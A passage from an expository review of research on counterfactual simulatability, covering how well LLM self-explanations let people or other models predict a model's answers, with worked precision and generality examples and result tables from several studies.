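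No people read the chains in this study, and what helps a model may not help a person. For instance, the tiny models that Puduppully and colleagues trained benefited from scrambled blocks that no person could follow.

### Predicting the model's answers

A reader who wants to predict a model needs an explanation that reveals how it will treat other questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this property counterfactual simulatability. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and infers what the model would answer to related questions. The researchers then ask the model those questions. They compute two scores, using only the questions for which the explanation implies an answer:

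precision = share of these questions that the model answers as the reader expected

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of these questions

Their introductory example is a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. Here is how the scoring could go, with made-up model answers:

| New question | Answer the explanation implies | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
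| Can sparrows fly? | yes | yes |
| Can penguins fly? | yes | no |
| Can ostriches fly? | yes | no |
| Can pigs use chopsticks? | none | not counted |

The reader's expectation is right for one of the three questions that count, so precision is 1/3. If the similarity measure is the Jaccard index, ignoring common words like "can", each pair of questions shares one word ("fly") out of three, so generality is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The model answers every question correctly, so the low precision is due entirely to its explanation.

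Chen, Zhong and colleagues also measured how similar the questions were, using BLEU and sentence cosine. BLEU is more suitable here than for grading arguments, because the aim is only to check whether the questions are varied.

A true and coherent explanation can still mislead. When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered "yes" and explained that people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to also answer "yes" when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it answered "no".

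To measure this at scale, Chen, Zhong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write ten new questions per explanation for StrategyQA, and three people judged each one. On these questions, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5's explanations and 81% to 84% for GPT-4's. Guessing would be right about half the time, since the answers are yes or no. Precision was similar whether the model wrote the explanation before or after its answer. The study didn't test readers who saw the model's answer without the explanation, so it doesn't show how much of the precision is due to the explanation.

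They also had people rate each explanation's plausibility. Comparing four explanations of the same answered question at a time, they found almost no correlation between plausibility and precision (Pearson 0.012, Spearman 0.021). Both measures are noisy, since two raters' plausibility scores had a correlation of about 0.38, and only about six of the ten questions per explanation were usable for measuring precision. The true correlation is probably somewhat higher, but a strong one should still have been visible. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the model more predictable.

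### Summaries and medical advice

A reader can use an explanation to predict a model's yes-or-no answer, but not the exact wording of its summary. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore check whether the output contains what the explanation led the reader to expect. A language model splits the explanation into small units, such as "mention the key event" and "include quotes". A new article is used only if it contains something for every unit to refer to. Precision is the share of units that appear in the explained model's summary of that article.

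Tests of explanations for medical advice need to distinguish the patient's details from the recommendations. For example, an explanation may mention a nose that has been blocked for three months and recommend seeing a specialist. The reader uses the details to judge whether the explanation applies to a new patient and, if it does, expects the new advice to include the same recommendation.

Student annotators judged the explanations of GPT-4 Turbo:

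| Task | When the model explained | Generality | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | Before the output | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| News summaries | After the output | 0.49 | 0.89 |
| Medical advice | Before the output | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Medical advice | After the output | 0.26 | 0.59 |

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that models can explain a skill, such as summarizing, better than they can explain decisions that depend on a lot of knowledge. The comparison probably favours summaries too much. Almost any competent summary includes the key event, so an explanation that predicts this will be precise even though the reader learns little about the particular model from it. A baseline without explanations would have shown how much readers learned from the explanations.

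The medical results have the opposite problem, because a small new detail can be a good reason to change the advice. If a patient with chest pain during exercise has also started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model should mention the supplement, even though its earlier explanation didn't. The automated steps also worked less well for medicine. Annotators found that GPT-4 Turbo had split only 57% of the medical explanations correctly, compared with 96% for summaries, and only 52 of the 90 new medical questions were usable.

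### Do explanations help to predict current models?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, supply the missing baseline. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on yes/no decisions about people described by a few features, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Another model, the predictor, then had to say what the first model would decide about a similar person, with and without its explanation. The similar people came from real records and differed in at most two features. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

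normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 10 of a possible 30 points, or 33%. Averaged over five predictors and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. It also varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

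To test whether models have special knowledge of their own decisions, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a different family's model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, predictors gained 35.9% from the models' own explanations and 31.7% from the replacements. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, which suggests some self-knowledge. But the replacements provided around nine-tenths of the benefit, so the predictors probably learned mostly how any sensible model would reason about such a case.

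Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the model's next decision wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve.

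Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested a different kind of explanation in a harder setting. They looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function randomNum in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A good explanation of the mistake should let a reader predict the effect of that edit.

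The explanations came from three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions or those of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools' output usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never stated a causal link between them. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how edits would change the models' own behaviour. They got much better at this, even on prompts from a new source. Training models to write explanations of their behaviour gave weaker, mixed results.

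The two studies are compatible, since Mayne and colleagues tested explanations that the models wrote themselves. Their setting was also easier, because a patient record has only a few features and an explanation that names the important ones is very informative. In the other study, an investigating model had flagged the odd behaviours as unexpected, and their causes are probably much harder to identify. Opus 4.8 could also work out a lot from the conversation alone, which leaves less for an explanation to add.

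### Different readers and different questions

Most of these results come from using models in place of people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to changed StrategyQA questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of 14 correct predictions out of 700 that could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, and an explanation that makes people surer without making them more accurate could do harm.

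Language models gained far more from explanations in the same study. A weaker model's accuracy rose by about 31 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, although these averages cover explanations by three models, not just GPT-4. On the items people also judged, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people on StrategyQA almost as well as people agreed with each other. The difference may come from the instructions, since their annotators had to decide whether the explanation logically implied an answer, while the 28 participants could predict in any way they liked. The stricter task is easier to automate but further from how people normally read.

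The choice of new questions also affects how much an explanation can help. Without explanations, the participants' accuracy was 82% when the change was to a word like "all" or "some", but 36% when it reversed an assumption in the question. Questions close to the original leave little room for improvement, because people can just expect the same answer. If a question is far from the original, the reader has to guess at things the explanation doesn't cover. Mayne and colleagues cite an example from earlier work in which a model says a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs more. To predict whether the model would say a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader has to guess what it would say about the weight of a dollar bill.

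Even the ranking of explanation types depends on the task. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested how well GPT-5-mini could predict three small models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. Reasoning that the small models wrote before answering raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while explanations they wrote afterwards raised it by only 3 to 4 points. The two earlier StrategyQA studies found no clear difference between these types.

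The large gain may be partly leakage, since each new question was about the same passage as the original. In one case, the reasoning included the statement that the passage doesn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine, and the new question was when that office was founded. GPT-5-mini then correctly predicted that the small model would decline to answer.

The same experiments give some evidence that content matters more than fluency. Quoting the sentence that had most influenced the small model's answer raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 10 to 17 points. When another model turned the influential evidence into a fluent explanation, the gain was only about 2 points. But the explanation had to fit into one short sentence, so it may also have lost some of the content.

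### Helpful but invalid

An explanation can help its reader even if it is wrong. Joshi and colleagues classed one explanation as useful for answering whether Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance. According to the explanation, the Harlem Renaissance began in the late 1600s and Capone was born in 1888. The movement began in the early twentieth century, but readers still reached the correct answer, "yes". The Rex fallacy could help in the same way. A reader who only wants to know whether Rex is a mammal will find the correct answer in its second sentence, even though the argument then draws an invalid conclusion.

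A false statement can make an explanation better at helping a reader predict a model's answers. If a model consistently answers as though all birds can fly, the explanation "all birds can fly" has perfect precision, because a reader can use it to predict those answers correctly, including the mistake about penguins. Tests of usefulness therefore can't replace step verification when the aim is valid reasoning.
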